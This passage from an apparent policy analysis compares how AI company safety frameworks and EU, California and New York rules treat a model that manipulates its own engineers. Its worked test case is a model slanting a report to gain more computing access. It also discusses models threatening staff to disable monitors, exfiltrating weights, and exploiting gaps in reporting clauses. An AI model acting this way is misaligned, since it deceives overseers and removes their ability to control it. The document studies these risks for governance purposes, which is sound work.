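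That objection affects what companies should measure. A dull but reliable model whose work engineers had stopped checking might do badly on a test of persuasion and still have all its requests granted. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues don't settle the question because they paired strangers, which left out the kind of trust that Rushing considers most important.

Another commenter on Rushing's post mentions a British police force that banned Israeli fans from a football match. Its decision cited an earlier visit by the team to the UK, but an AI system had made up that visit. As the commenter tells it, the police used what the AI had given them without needing to be persuaded. This supports Rushing's account of how false beliefs spread. But the error was discovered and the local police chief resigned, which is roughly how institutions deal with bad human advice.

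An experiment could separate the effects of trust and rhetoric. Experienced engineers would work with a model on real tasks for several weeks, with some seeing it make frequent mistakes and others hardly any. The model would then request access that, according to the logs, it didn't need. Half the engineers in each group would receive a careful argument for the request, and the rest would receive only the request. If Rushing is right, the model's record should affect approvals much more than its arguments do. Another group could work with a human adviser who had an equally good record. If these engineers approved the adviser's unjustified requests just as often, the comparison with human advisers would hold, at least for one adviser dealing with one engineer.

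AI companies could gather some evidence from their own staff without waiting for such a study. They could measure whether engineers open the logs less often before approving requests as they get used to a model. They could also plant an occasional unjustified request, much as security teams send fake phishing emails. If the engineers who trust the model most are also the ones who approve the planted requests, training them to recognise manipulative language will do little good. Requiring them to read the logs, however reliable the model has been, would probably help more.

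## How company safety frameworks classify the risk

Unless a company treats the manipulation of its own staff as a danger, it has little reason to plant unjustified requests or check whether its engineers read the logs. OpenAI and Google have both included persuasion or manipulation in their safety frameworks, but mostly as a risk to the public. Those provisions fit the test case poorly, since it involves a model used within the company that developed it persuading an engineer to give it more access. The provisions on misaligned models fit better, although they focus on technical ways to evade oversight.

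### OpenAI's persuasion category

The first version of the Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023) rated models low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A low rating for persuasion meant that a model was about as persuasive as a poor article, and a medium rating meant that it matched a typical op-ed or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. A model rated high was as effective as a "country-wide change agent". A critical model could persuade "almost anyone to take action on a belief that goes against their natural interest", which OpenAI thought would make it a powerful weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy.

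Under these ratings, OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and would stop developing one that still scored critical.

OpenAI's persuasion category extended beyond politics to include tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving away access or information). OpenAI planned to run its evaluations before, during and after training, so it could have examined the model in the test case long before release.

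However, the scale probably wouldn't have blocked that model's release. It measured how persuasive a model was with people in general, while the model in the test case needs to convince one busy engineer who already relies on its work. Writing a slanted report about a stalled project takes no more skill than a competent colleague has, which would rate as medium on the scale. OpenAI recognised that a medium model could help with social engineering, much as a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce would, but was still willing to release one.

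The scale would also have been hard to apply by 2026. Hackenburg and colleagues found AI more persuasive than champion debaters, which is well beyond a conversation with a randomly chosen person. It is unclear whether this amounts to a country-wide change agent, and a model's release would have depended on the answer.

### Why OpenAI removed the category

OpenAI dropped persuasion on 15 April 2025. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

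- *Plausible*: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- *Measurable*: it can find or build tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- *Severe*: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- *Net new*: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021.
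- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people would feel the harm at once, or would have no feasible way to remedy it.

OpenAI gave two reasons for the removal. It thought many of the problems with AI persuasion needed societal solutions, and it said persuasion risks did not fit the criteria. It didn't say which of the five criteria they failed, although it mentioned its definition of severe harm in the same sentence.

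OpenAI did not replace the persuasion category with anything else in the framework. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec (which describes how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also cited its support for state laws on labelling the origin of AI-generated content.

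Most of these measures don't apply to the test case. The engineer isn't running a campaign, no customer has broken the terms of use, and the engineer already knows that an AI wrote the report, so labeling it would not help. The Model Spec is more relevant, because a model that followed it wouldn't slant its reports to gain access. But the model in the test case has an aim that nobody gave it, so OpenAI could not assume that it would follow the Model Spec.

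### The dispute over the removal

Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions for Fortune in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake to downgrade deception while language models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutions, said persuasion could be existentially dangerous for children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might drop risks from their guidelines just as their systems were getting close to posing them.

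Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe was more neutral. He thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a problem for society and regulators, or dealing with it through the company's existing rules on development and use. An AI safety researcher who asked to remain anonymous defended the change. He considered terms of use a reasonable way to deal with disinformation, and said persuasion was a more ambiguous harm than help with a biological or cyber attack and harder to test for before release.

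All of this concerned the public, either as a model's target or as its users. The objection closest to the test case is in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI. He had praised the first framework for including persuasion, which he said similar frameworks at other companies lacked. He thinks only the last criterion could explain the removal, and he accepts the reasoning that a company has less need to prepare in advance for a harm that people can repair after it begins.

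He complains that OpenAI's concerns about persuasion are "mundane and reversible", and argues that the threat won't stay that way. Persuasion can be impossible to undo because the people who would have to undo it have been persuaded not to. A model that deserved a critical rating could convince the people who talked to it, and perhaps other AI systems, that it did not deserve one. He expects the problem to start well below the critical level.

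The experiments so far don't show persuasion this strong, since the effects faded or researchers could correct them. But the participants had no authority over the model, and the researchers hadn't been persuaded themselves. Mowshowitz's argument is stronger when applied to a company. A model wouldn't need to be extraordinarily persuasive to mislead evaluators who rely on its own summary of its test results. A slanted summary could lead them to rate the model as harmless, and they would then have no reason to repeat the tests.

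Manipulation of overseers also seems to meet OpenAI's five criteria better than manipulation of voters does. One plausible path to severe harm is that a manipulated employee helps a model copy its weights out of the company. The harm might be irremediable if copies of the weights spread. The risk is net new because the manipulator is a frontier model. The severity depends on what the model does after it escapes, but OpenAI accepts a similarly indirect path to harm for self-improvement. It tracks that risk partly because research could speed up beyond its ability to oversee its models.

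Measurement is the weak point, as the anonymous researcher suggested, because no established test covers manipulation of AI company staff. The test case meets the last criterion only if the model does something irreversible with its extra machines before anyone takes them back.

### What the 2025 framework does with the test case

Parts of the old category remain under other names. Besides its tracked categories, OpenAI has *research categories* for capabilities that don't meet the criteria for tracking but might still contribute to severe harm. One is long-range autonomy, which OpenAI defines as the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions, including successful social engineering, without human direction. Another is undermining safeguards, which includes deception, collusion with the models that monitor a system, and gradual sabotage.

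The test case fits the second of these fairly well, since the engineer's control over permissions is a safeguard and the model loosens it by selectively omitting information. The removal was therefore narrower than it first appears. OpenAI stopped tracking influence on the public but kept some interest in models that deceive their overseers.

A research category has no capability threshold, however. OpenAI promises to study the danger, develop ways to measure it and publish summaries where feasible. Its other responses apply only once a model reaches the High or Critical level in a tracked category (biology, cyber attack or AI research). OpenAI would then have to consider any ability or tendency of the model to undermine its safeguards when judging whether they are sufficient. If OpenAI knew that the model in the test case slanted its reports, the framework would require it to take that into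 account only if the model had also reached one of those levels.

The firmest requirement is that OpenAI must have safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model that reaches High in the cybersecurity category. A model that reaches High for self-improvement needs tighter security but not those safeguards, even though a model used for AI research is the obvious candidate for the test case. Mowshowitz found this odd, because OpenAI acknowledges that several categories pose risks from misaligned models. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the change, welcomes the new attention to misalignment in internal deployment but makes the same complaint about the cybersecurity trigger.

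OpenAI explains the trigger in technical terms. The company is concerned that a model could get past sandboxes (closed environments for running code) and monitoring software, damaging its ability to track every other risk. A model that persuaded an engineer to open the sandbox would do the same damage without any hacking skill.

In practice, the trigger may matter less than it did. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. If the model in the test case were as capable as Astra, the rules on misalignment would apply to it because of its hacking ability, however it got more machines.

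Even then, the safeguards may not stop it. OpenAI lists five kinds of claim it could use to show that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm: the model can't act autonomously, it has good values, it follows instructions, oversight would catch it, or it lacks the access it would need. OpenAI suggests oversight measures such as having people approve an agent's actions, and limits on access such as restricted credentials and permissions. In the test case, the model has persuaded the person who approves its actions to relax its permissions, so one conversation weakens the claims about both oversight and access.

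OpenAI's proposed tests of these safeguards might not reveal the problem. Staff could train a hostile agent and see whether monitors detect it, or measure whether people understand a monitor's warnings and act on them in time. These are good tests of a monitor, but they show little about what the engineer will do if the monitor raises no warning about a plausible request for machines.

The security rules for High-capability models offer more protection. OpenAI requires access to be limited to what a job needs, and wants more than one person to approve changes to critical infrastructure. A second approver who read the logs could have stopped the engineer's change. But a company might not count a few extra machines for a stalled project as critical infrastructure.

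The framework also determines who decides whether to release a model, and therefore who could be manipulated into releasing it. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may do so without the group. The board can reverse that decision. This makes responsibility clear, but it also means that only a few people would have to be misled by a safety report for a model to be released.

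### OpenAI's second framework

OpenAI also publishes a *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its obligations under Californian law and the EU's code of practice. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, it names harmful manipulation as a risk category. It has a separate category for loss of control. OpenAI says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document applies the relevant parts of it to specific legal duties.

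OpenAI describes harmful manipulation as risk from "the strategic distortion of human behavior". That wording would cover the engineer's case, but OpenAI's examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to sway public opinion or undermine democracy. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and has set no risk levels for manipulation. It also thinks monitoring after deployment may work better than testing beforehand. That makes sense for an influence operation that needs thousands of accounts, but in the test case the engineer may make the change before the model has any outside users to monitor.

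Loss of control is a better fit. OpenAI lists deception by a model as a possible cause and evasion of its developer's controls as a possible result. The category also covers any autonomous conduct that would be extortion if a human did it, so it would clearly include a model blackmailing an engineer. The framework applies to internal use "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight mechanisms.

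OpenAI divides loss of control into three tiers by how autonomous, deceptive and hard to monitor a model is. A model in the middle tier does complex work about as well as a human expert and can reliably avoid detection, even by monitors that read its reasoning. A model in the top tier outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and can gain resources despite active efforts to stop it. Both descriptions assume that somebody is trying to catch or stop the model, but in the test case the engineer is trying to help it. A model that is bad at hiding from monitors could therefore be placed in the lowest tier even if people trust it enough to give it whatever it asks for.

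OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm from loss of control but is still working out how to assess manipulation. The test case would therefore get a less developed assessment if OpenAI's staff classified it as manipulation because the method was persuasion than if they classified it as loss of control because of the possible outcome.

This framework also has a lower threshold for severity. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework's threshold is thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Tests of staff manipulation would therefore be easier to justify under this framework.

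### The rewrite announced in August 2026

OpenAI is rewriting the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company announced the rewrite after its agents broke into Hugging Face and Astra came close to the Critical level for cybersecurity. Much of the framework dated from 2023, and OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing thresholds first set that year.

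OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new version by mid-November 2026. On 1 September it was still judging Astra by the Preparedness Framework and linking to the framework's April 2025 announcement. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, and said OpenAI was working on a framework to codify such practices. That planned framework may or may not be the promised rewrite.

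OpenAI's practice has changed faster than its published categories. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes a monitoring system that examines models' actions, tool use and reasoning and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. OpenAI has also added controls during training to discourage deception and attempts to bypass safeguards. These measures could help in the test case, where a monitor might detect a decision to leave out inconvenient facts if the model spelled out that decision in its reasoning.

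OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, covers alignment testing and behaviour monitoring in internal deployment. According to a Chinese news summary, OpenAI staff can give models used inside the company access to the wider internet and to the company's code, internal infrastructure and Slack, a workplace messaging service. OpenAI accepts that this raises the risk. It relies on alignment, system-level protections and real-time monitoring, and it watches especially for models that bypass security restrictions, leak data or send sensitive information to unauthorised destinations. A model could send an employee a misleading Slack message without doing any of these.

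OpenAI can now also stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of receiving a command. This greatly limits what a model could do with wrongly granted access, provided somebody realises the command is needed.

In 2023 OpenAI gave the technical work and upkeep of the framework to a dedicated Preparedness team, whose work covered risks including excessive autonomy. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in late July 2026 and divided its work among other groups. Specialists in cyber attacks may well understand that subject better than a central team did, but a case that combines persuasion, internal permissions and misalignment doesn't obviously belong to any one of those groups.

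### Google's manipulation threshold

Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, bases its manipulation threshold on the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026). The framework has two main parts, one on misuse and the other on both misalignment and machine-learning research. Google placed harmful manipulation under misuse, alongside cyber attack and weapons of mass destruction.

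A model reaches Google's *critical capability level* for manipulation if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations Google has identified, and if severe additional harm could reasonably be expected as a result. Google calls the threshold exploratory and expects that it may change a lot. It recommends only moderately strict security for models at this level, partly because it expects harm from manipulation to develop slowly and thinks society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. Those assumptions are reasonable for a propaganda campaign, but harm could develop much faster if a model manipulated an engineer, who can change a permission in a minute.

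The threshold's wording could cover AI company staff, since it allows Google to identify internal approvals as a high-stakes situation. But the threshold is listed under misuse, which Google defines as harm by *threat actors*, people who use a deployed or stolen model to do damage. The test case falls outside that definition because nobody is using the model to deceive the engineer.

Even if a fraudster were using the model, the deployment safeguards would not cover the test case. Once a model reaches a misuse threshold, Google requires measures such as monitoring, account moderation and user verification to bring the risk of external deployment to an acceptable level, but it explicitly exempts internal deployment and further development. Google believes that its ordinary controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, are enough to deal with employees who might misuse a model.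 Those controls are meant to catch disloyal staff, but the engineer in the test case is loyal and authorized to make the change.

### Google's threshold for stealth

The part on misalignment is more promising. In version 3.1, Google introduced *tracked capability levels* for risks that are significant but less than severe, one of which concerns *stealth and situational awareness*. A model reaches this level if it is so good at discovering and using facts about its situation, and at getting around "basic oversight mechanisms", that Google cannot rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. Google then periodically assesses the risk from misalignment, taking high-risk internal deployments into account.

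Google classifies an internal deployment as high-risk if the use could enable a severe threat. Its examples are building internal security infrastructure and automating machine-learning research. The model in the test case writes and runs research code, so it might qualify if it does enough of the research by itself, but a model that only tidied up an engineer's scripts probably wouldn't.

Whether the model reaches the level depends on what counts as stealth, which Google defines as an ability to circumvent basic oversight mechanisms. An engineer's approval is an oversight mechanism in the ordinary sense, and a model that wins it with a one-sided report has defeated its purpose, so on this reading the definition covers the test case. But "stealth" more naturally suggests avoiding notice, and the model asked the right person for access, openly and in writing. Google's one example of an additional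 safeguard here is monitoring a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. On the narrower reading, a model that was persuasive but bad at evading monitors would stay below the threshold.

A model could also reach the level through technical skill alone. The risk assessment would then have to consider its tendencies as well as its capabilities, and a careful assessor could include the risk that it would mislead staff. The narrow reading is therefore most dangerous for a model that can evade oversight only by manipulating people.

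Google has higher thresholds for AI research, which a model reaches when it has substantially accelerated AI progress, or when it can fully automate, at roughly comparable cost, the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities. At these levels, Google requires a safety case and safeguards for high-risk internal deployments. The safeguards may include monitoring, audits and limits on what the model can access. Google also recommends stronger security, with measures to prevent anyone from gaining access to the model's weights unilaterally. These measures would help against a model that needed only one person's agreement, but because they are designed to protect the weights, they might not apply to a request for more machines.

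Anthropic's 2025 threshold, the ability to do a junior researcher's job, was comparable. Under both companies' rules, a model like the one in the test case would call for further safeguards because of its research ability. A less capable model that engineers had come to trust could make the same request without reaching either threshold.

The timing of Google's tests leaves another gap. Google fully assesses a new model's capabilities before the first external deployment, but the test case happens months earlier. Google also says that it manages risk throughout development, and it sets alert thresholds to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. But its approval requirement for high-risk internal deployments applies to models that have reached one of these levels, so the protection depends on Google discovering that a model has done so before its engineers start relying on it.

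### The frameworks compared

The same conversation with an engineer gets a different treatment in each of OpenAI's three documents and in Google's:

| Framework | Is manipulation named? | Heading | Internal deployment | Result for the test case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, 2023 | Yes, as persuasion | A tracked category of its own | Tests during training; a critical rating stops development | Inside the category, but probably rated too low to restrict the model |
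| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, 2025 | No, though research categories include deception and social engineering | Undermining safeguards; long-range autonomy | Misalignment safeguards for large-scale use if the model is High in cybersecurity | Covered if the model's hacking ability triggers the safeguards |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Yes, without risk tiers | Harmful manipulation; deception comes under loss of control | In some cases, where a model gets around oversight | Fits loss of control, but the tiers don't measure influence on staff |
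| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, 2026 | Yes, as an exploratory threshold | Misuse | Exempt from misuse safeguards; high-risk uses covered under misalignment | Outside manipulation; under misalignment if stealth includes persuading staff, or if the model reaches a level in another way |

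## How laws and codes classify the risk

Laws and codes now set some of the risk categories in companies' safety frameworks. The European Union and California have set out risks that developers of the most capable models should assess, and New York has adopted much of California's wording. The EU's code lists manipulation and loss of control as separate risks. California's law has no manipulation category, but one of its clauses describes something very close to an AI manipulating its developers or overseers.

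### The EU's two categories

The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter concerns only models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced on the EU market, and the drafters assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have duties for these models. Companies that don't sign can show in other ways that they comply. The European Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding access to a model or ordering its recall, apply from 2 August 2026, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

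Signatories must assess four named risks for every model the chapter covers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber attack and harmful manipulation. They therefore can't drop manipulation altogether, as OpenAI did in its Preparedness Framework.

The Code lists misalignment, deception, power-seeking and resistance to having goals changed among the things that may lead to loss of control. The list doesn't include evading oversight, but the glossary mentions it in defining deception. Deception there means behaviour that "systematically" produces false beliefs in others, expressly including behaviour that serves goals involving the evasion of oversight, such as a model deliberately underperforming when it detects a test.

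This definition doesn't require intent, so it could cover a model that flatters engineers only because training rewarded approval. It doesn't require a false statement either. The "systematically" requirement is harder to meet, since a single slanted report might be a fluke. The developer could test for a pattern by giving the model similar incentives to seek access on other projects and checking whether it leaves out the bad news each time.

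A separate appendix lists *sources* of systemic risk, factors that might give rise to any of the four. They include the capabilities "to manipulate, persuade, or deceive" and to evade human oversight, a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways, and misalignment with what people intend. The list also covers a model's circumstances, such as its access to tools and computing power and the level of human oversight. Manipulation thus appears in the Code twice, as a risk of its own and as a possible cause of other risks. In the test case, the model's method and the machines it obtains are both on the list of sources.

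### Whether an engineer is a high-stakes decision-maker

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework illustrates harmful manipulation with campaigns aimed at the public. The Code's wider definition covers strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting either large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. A model could therefore pose this risk by influencing a handful of people. The definition gives particular weight to multi-turn conversations and to influence that people can't reasonably detect.

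The Code doesn't specify who counts as a high-stakes decision-maker, and nothing in the definition excludes a developer's own staff. A chief executive deciding whether to release a dangerous model would seem to qualify, as would a member of the committee that advises on the release. The engineer in the test case is harder to classify, because a request for a few extra machines looks routine and the stakes are high only because of an aim the engineer doesn't know about.

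The Code's rules of interpretation favour including the engineer. Where the list of risks is ambiguous, signatories should interpret it in good faith, considering the probability and severity of the harm. That suggests judging a decision by its possible consequences, even if it seemed minor to the person who made it. The Code also names "asymmetric impact" as a characteristic that can contribute to systemic risk, meaning that a few actors or events can trigger disproportionately large effects.

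Other parts of the wording count against this reading. The definition ends with the danger to democratic processes and fundamental rights, and neither is obviously at issue when an engineer allocates computing power. The definition also refers to risks from "enabling" manipulation, and the same word in the definitions for weapons and cyber attack seems to imply that the model is helping a human attacker. However, those two definitions also mention malicious actors, while the manipulation definition doesn't. The manipulation definition leaves more room for a model acting on its own than Google's threshold does, since Google lists manipulation under misuse.

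The AI Act's definition of systemic risk also requires an effect that can spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the companies and users that build on a model. One engineer's decision has no such effect unless something much bigger follows, such as the model copying its weights out of the company. A signatory could reasonably treat executives, safety committees and officials as high-stakes decision-makers and still disagree with a regulator about whether the engineer counts as one.

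### What a signatory owes when a case fits both

Under the Code, signatories can place the risk under more than one heading. For each of the four risks, a signatory writes scenarios, tests the model, works out how the harm could happen and estimates its probability and severity. It then compares the model with risk levels it set in advance, called *tiers*. It may go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model, including using it internally, only if it judges both the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable.

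What a signatory tests depends heavily on its scenarios. If its manipulation scenarios all concern elections and its loss-of-control scenarios all concern models that break out of sandboxes, it could complete both assessments without considering whether the model could mislead an engineer. It might only study the model's persuasion of members of the public and test whether the model can evade monitors. If it includes the test case under either heading, it has to analyse whether the model could mislead an engineer. Including the case under both may not require twice the work, because one study of engineers could inform both assessments, and the signatory documents all its risks in the same report to the AI Office.

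The requirement to judge overall risk might also help with a model that is fairly persuasive and fairly good at avoiding notice but crosses neither threshold. The Code includes the possibility of one risk triggering another, but it gives companies no method for combining two middling results, so much would depend on the assessors' judgement.

Signatories must set tiers for the four named risks. A signatory that finds tiers unsuitable may use other criteria only for risks it identified itself. OpenAI's published framework sets no tiers for manipulation, which seems to conflict with this rule. But signatories only have to publish a summary of their frameworks, and the AI Office may have seen more than the public has.

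*PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, from the digital policy project CADE, describes the third meeting of the Commission's Signatory Taskforce, a forum on putting the Code into practice. At the meeting, held in 2026, companies and regulators discussed how companies should identify manipulation scenarios and forecast when models will reach higher levels of capability. A shared list of scenarios could do more than a new definition to address manipulation of a developer's own staff, since including one such scenario would give every signatory a reason to test for it.

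At its fourth meeting, on 17 July, the Taskforce discussed monitoring models after release. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the AI Office considered how information on a model's real-world use and behaviour could complement pre-release tests. Such information would come too late for the test case.

The Code's timetable has the same weakness, though a company could correct it. Signatories must complete and report a full assessment by the time they put a model on the market. Before then, they must run lighter tests at "trigger points" they choose, which can be based on time, training compute or what the model has access to. A developer could therefore require new tests whenever a model's internal access widens significantly. The engineer's change would then prompt tests even though the engineer saw nothing wrong with it, provided that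 someone other than the model decides what counts as significant.

The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm, whichever category the signatory has used. The signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to people's health or rights, to property or to the environment. In the test case, the engineer's change would probably be no more than a *near miss*, an event that could have become a serious incident but did not. Signatories must consider near misses in their own assessments, but the Code sets no deadline for reporting one to the AI Office.

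The five-day deadline covers the *exfiltration* of model weights, which the glossary defines as access or transfer by the model or by an unauthorised actor. If the model persuades an employee who has authority over the weights to move them, it is unclear whether this counts as exfiltration, because the employee acted within their authority and the model only talked to them. The deadline would probably still apply, since exfiltration is only one example of a serious breach, but a company that did not want to report the incident could argue otherwise.

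### Models as insider threats

The Code's security rules also address this danger. Its glossary defines *insider threats* as hostile operations by people, AI models or AI systems that have access to sensitive resources within an organisation. Signatories must protect against sabotage by models and against models' attempts to copy their own weights.

Some of the protections the Code lists are poorly suited to stopping a manipulative model. Background checks and sandboxes do little when a loyal engineer agrees to the model's request. The Code recommends filtering emails for suspicious links and attachments to reduce the risk of social engineering, but a model can also manipulate staff through an honest-looking report about a stalled project, which the filter would miss if it had no links or attachments.

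Staff training is more promising. Signatories must train people to recognise and report insider threats, and since the definition of an insider threat includes models, the training could cover a model that keeps asking for more access. Signatories must also test the integrity of their personnel periodically. These tests are presumably meant to catch corrupt employees, but a company could also use them to plant unjustified requests from a model and see who approves them.

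These rules mainly protect the model's weights. The EU AI Office has signatories limit how many people have direct access to unreleased weights, so there are fewer people a model could usefully persuade. A request for more machines doesn't involve the weights, and the engineer could probably grant it without breaking any of these rules.

### California's clause on deceiving the developer

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The act applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

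The law centers on *catastrophic risk*, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyber attack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Manipulation isn't on the list, and the legislature's findings name only hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples of its concerns.

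Developers must report any *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law recognises four kinds:

- Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or removal, results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
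- A model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the clause on deception applies before anyone has been harmed. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, so it would not have covered Anthropic's blackmail experiments even if the model had lied in them.

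The test case meets most of this clause's conditions. The engineer works for the developer and controls the model's permissions, and the model gets past that control with a one-sided report. The phrase "deceptive techniques" seems broad enough to cover selective omission, but the law doesn't define it, so a developer might argue that a report with no false sentence in it isn't deceptive. It is less clear that the change demonstrates materially greater catastrophic risk. Access to a few extra machines may not, but access to the weights or to the monitoring software probably would. The developer makes that judgement first, because the developer decides whether there is anything to report.

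SB 53 can cover the deception of overseers without a manipulation category because its criterion is the effect on the developer's controls. Unlike OpenAI's old persuasion scale, it does not require anyone to measure how persuasive the model is with people in general.

### Influence that the clause leaves out

Truthful persuasion appears to fall outside the clause. An engineer who grants a sound and candid request for more machines hasn't been deceived, even if the model then uses the machines for its own purposes. One practical reason to leave such cases out is that engineers grant sound requests all the time, and a developer could identify the dangerous ones only if it already knew the model was misaligned.

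The reason for exempting threats is less clear. Suppose that a model, in ordinary use at its developer, threatens to reveal an engineer's secret unless the engineer turns off a monitor. The threat is genuine, so the model has not deceived the engineer. The engineer gives in, but a colleague restores the monitor the next day and no harm results. The law lists extortion as catastrophic conduct, but the developer must report it only if it causes harm on a catastrophic scale. If the model had instead used a fake maintenance notice to get the monitor turned off, the developer would probably have had to report the incident.

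A model that threatens an engineer may also deceive its developer. It has a reason to hide the exchange from the rest of the company, and deleting a log to do so would be deception. But if the engineer hides the exchange out of fear, the clause on deception doesn't obviously apply. Nor does it obviously apply to a bribe that deceives nobody involved, and bribery isn't among the crimes the law lists. Flattery may fall outside the clause because the clause covers deception used *to* subvert controls, which suggests a purpose. A model that praises a weak monitoring plan because people like praise may not have that purpose.

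The EU's wording covers some of these cases better. The Code defines loss of control by its result, so the category could cover a model that lies, threatens or argues honestly, if people risk losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut it down. A threat to reveal one engineer's secret might also count as personalised targeting under the Code's harmful manipulation category.

California's clause also covers only deception aimed at the model's developer. In July 2026, a Mythos 5 agent invented people to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. This happened during an evaluation, but the evaluation was a hacking exercise and was not designed to elicit deception. The incident seems to fall outside the clause because the agent's target was neither Anthropic nor a member of its staff. A model that misled a government official would fall outside it for the same reason.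 An outside evaluator is an intermediate case, since a developer that relies on the evaluator's findings could call them part of its own monitoring.

A developer may still have to plan for influence that it wouldn't have to report. A model "evading the control" of its developer is a catastrophic risk, whatever means it uses, if the possible harm is large enough. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model will circumvent oversight mechanisms. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of that risk, normally every three months. These duties apply before a model's release, so they suit the test case better than the EU's report, which is due at market launch. But as with Google's threshold for stealth, a developer could read "circumventing" as covering only technical tricks and leave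 persuasion out of its assessment.

AGORA's text also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. If a model had misled the safety team about its own test results, executives might publish a false account of its safety without breaking the law. That is fair to the executives, who didn't know, but the penalty for false statements then offers little protection against errors that come from the model. A developer would have more reason to check the results independently if relying on the model's own summary counted as unreasonable.

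### New York's version

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 and a final version on 27 March 2026. The final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, replaced the original text with one much closer to California's. The two states' laws use the same wording on the two points that matter most for the test case. The bill text published by the New York State Senate includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's article *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reproduces the clause on deceptive techniques with the same conditions as SB 53. New York's law therefore has the same gaps for threats, bribes and honest persuasion.

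The earlier version of the bill, as introduced in the New York State Senate, took another approach. Its list of safety incidents begins with a model "autonomously engaging" in certain behaviour, if the incident gives demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Because it starts from autonomy, this definition could have covered threats as well as lies. It might also have produced many more reports, since models now do a great deal without anyone directing each step.

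New York's law differs from California's mainly in when developers must report. Wiley, another law firm, explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. California's period starts when the developer discovers the incident.

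The difference could matter a lot for manipulation, because the person best placed to discover it is the one the model has misled. Suppose a colleague notices that the model's report left out every failed run, but the engineer who relied on the report insists that the decision was sound. A developer in California might say that it hasn't yet discovered an incident and keep investigating. In New York, the missing runs could be enough for a reasonable belief, if the access was serious enough to raise catastrophic risk. A developer that fails to report there faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

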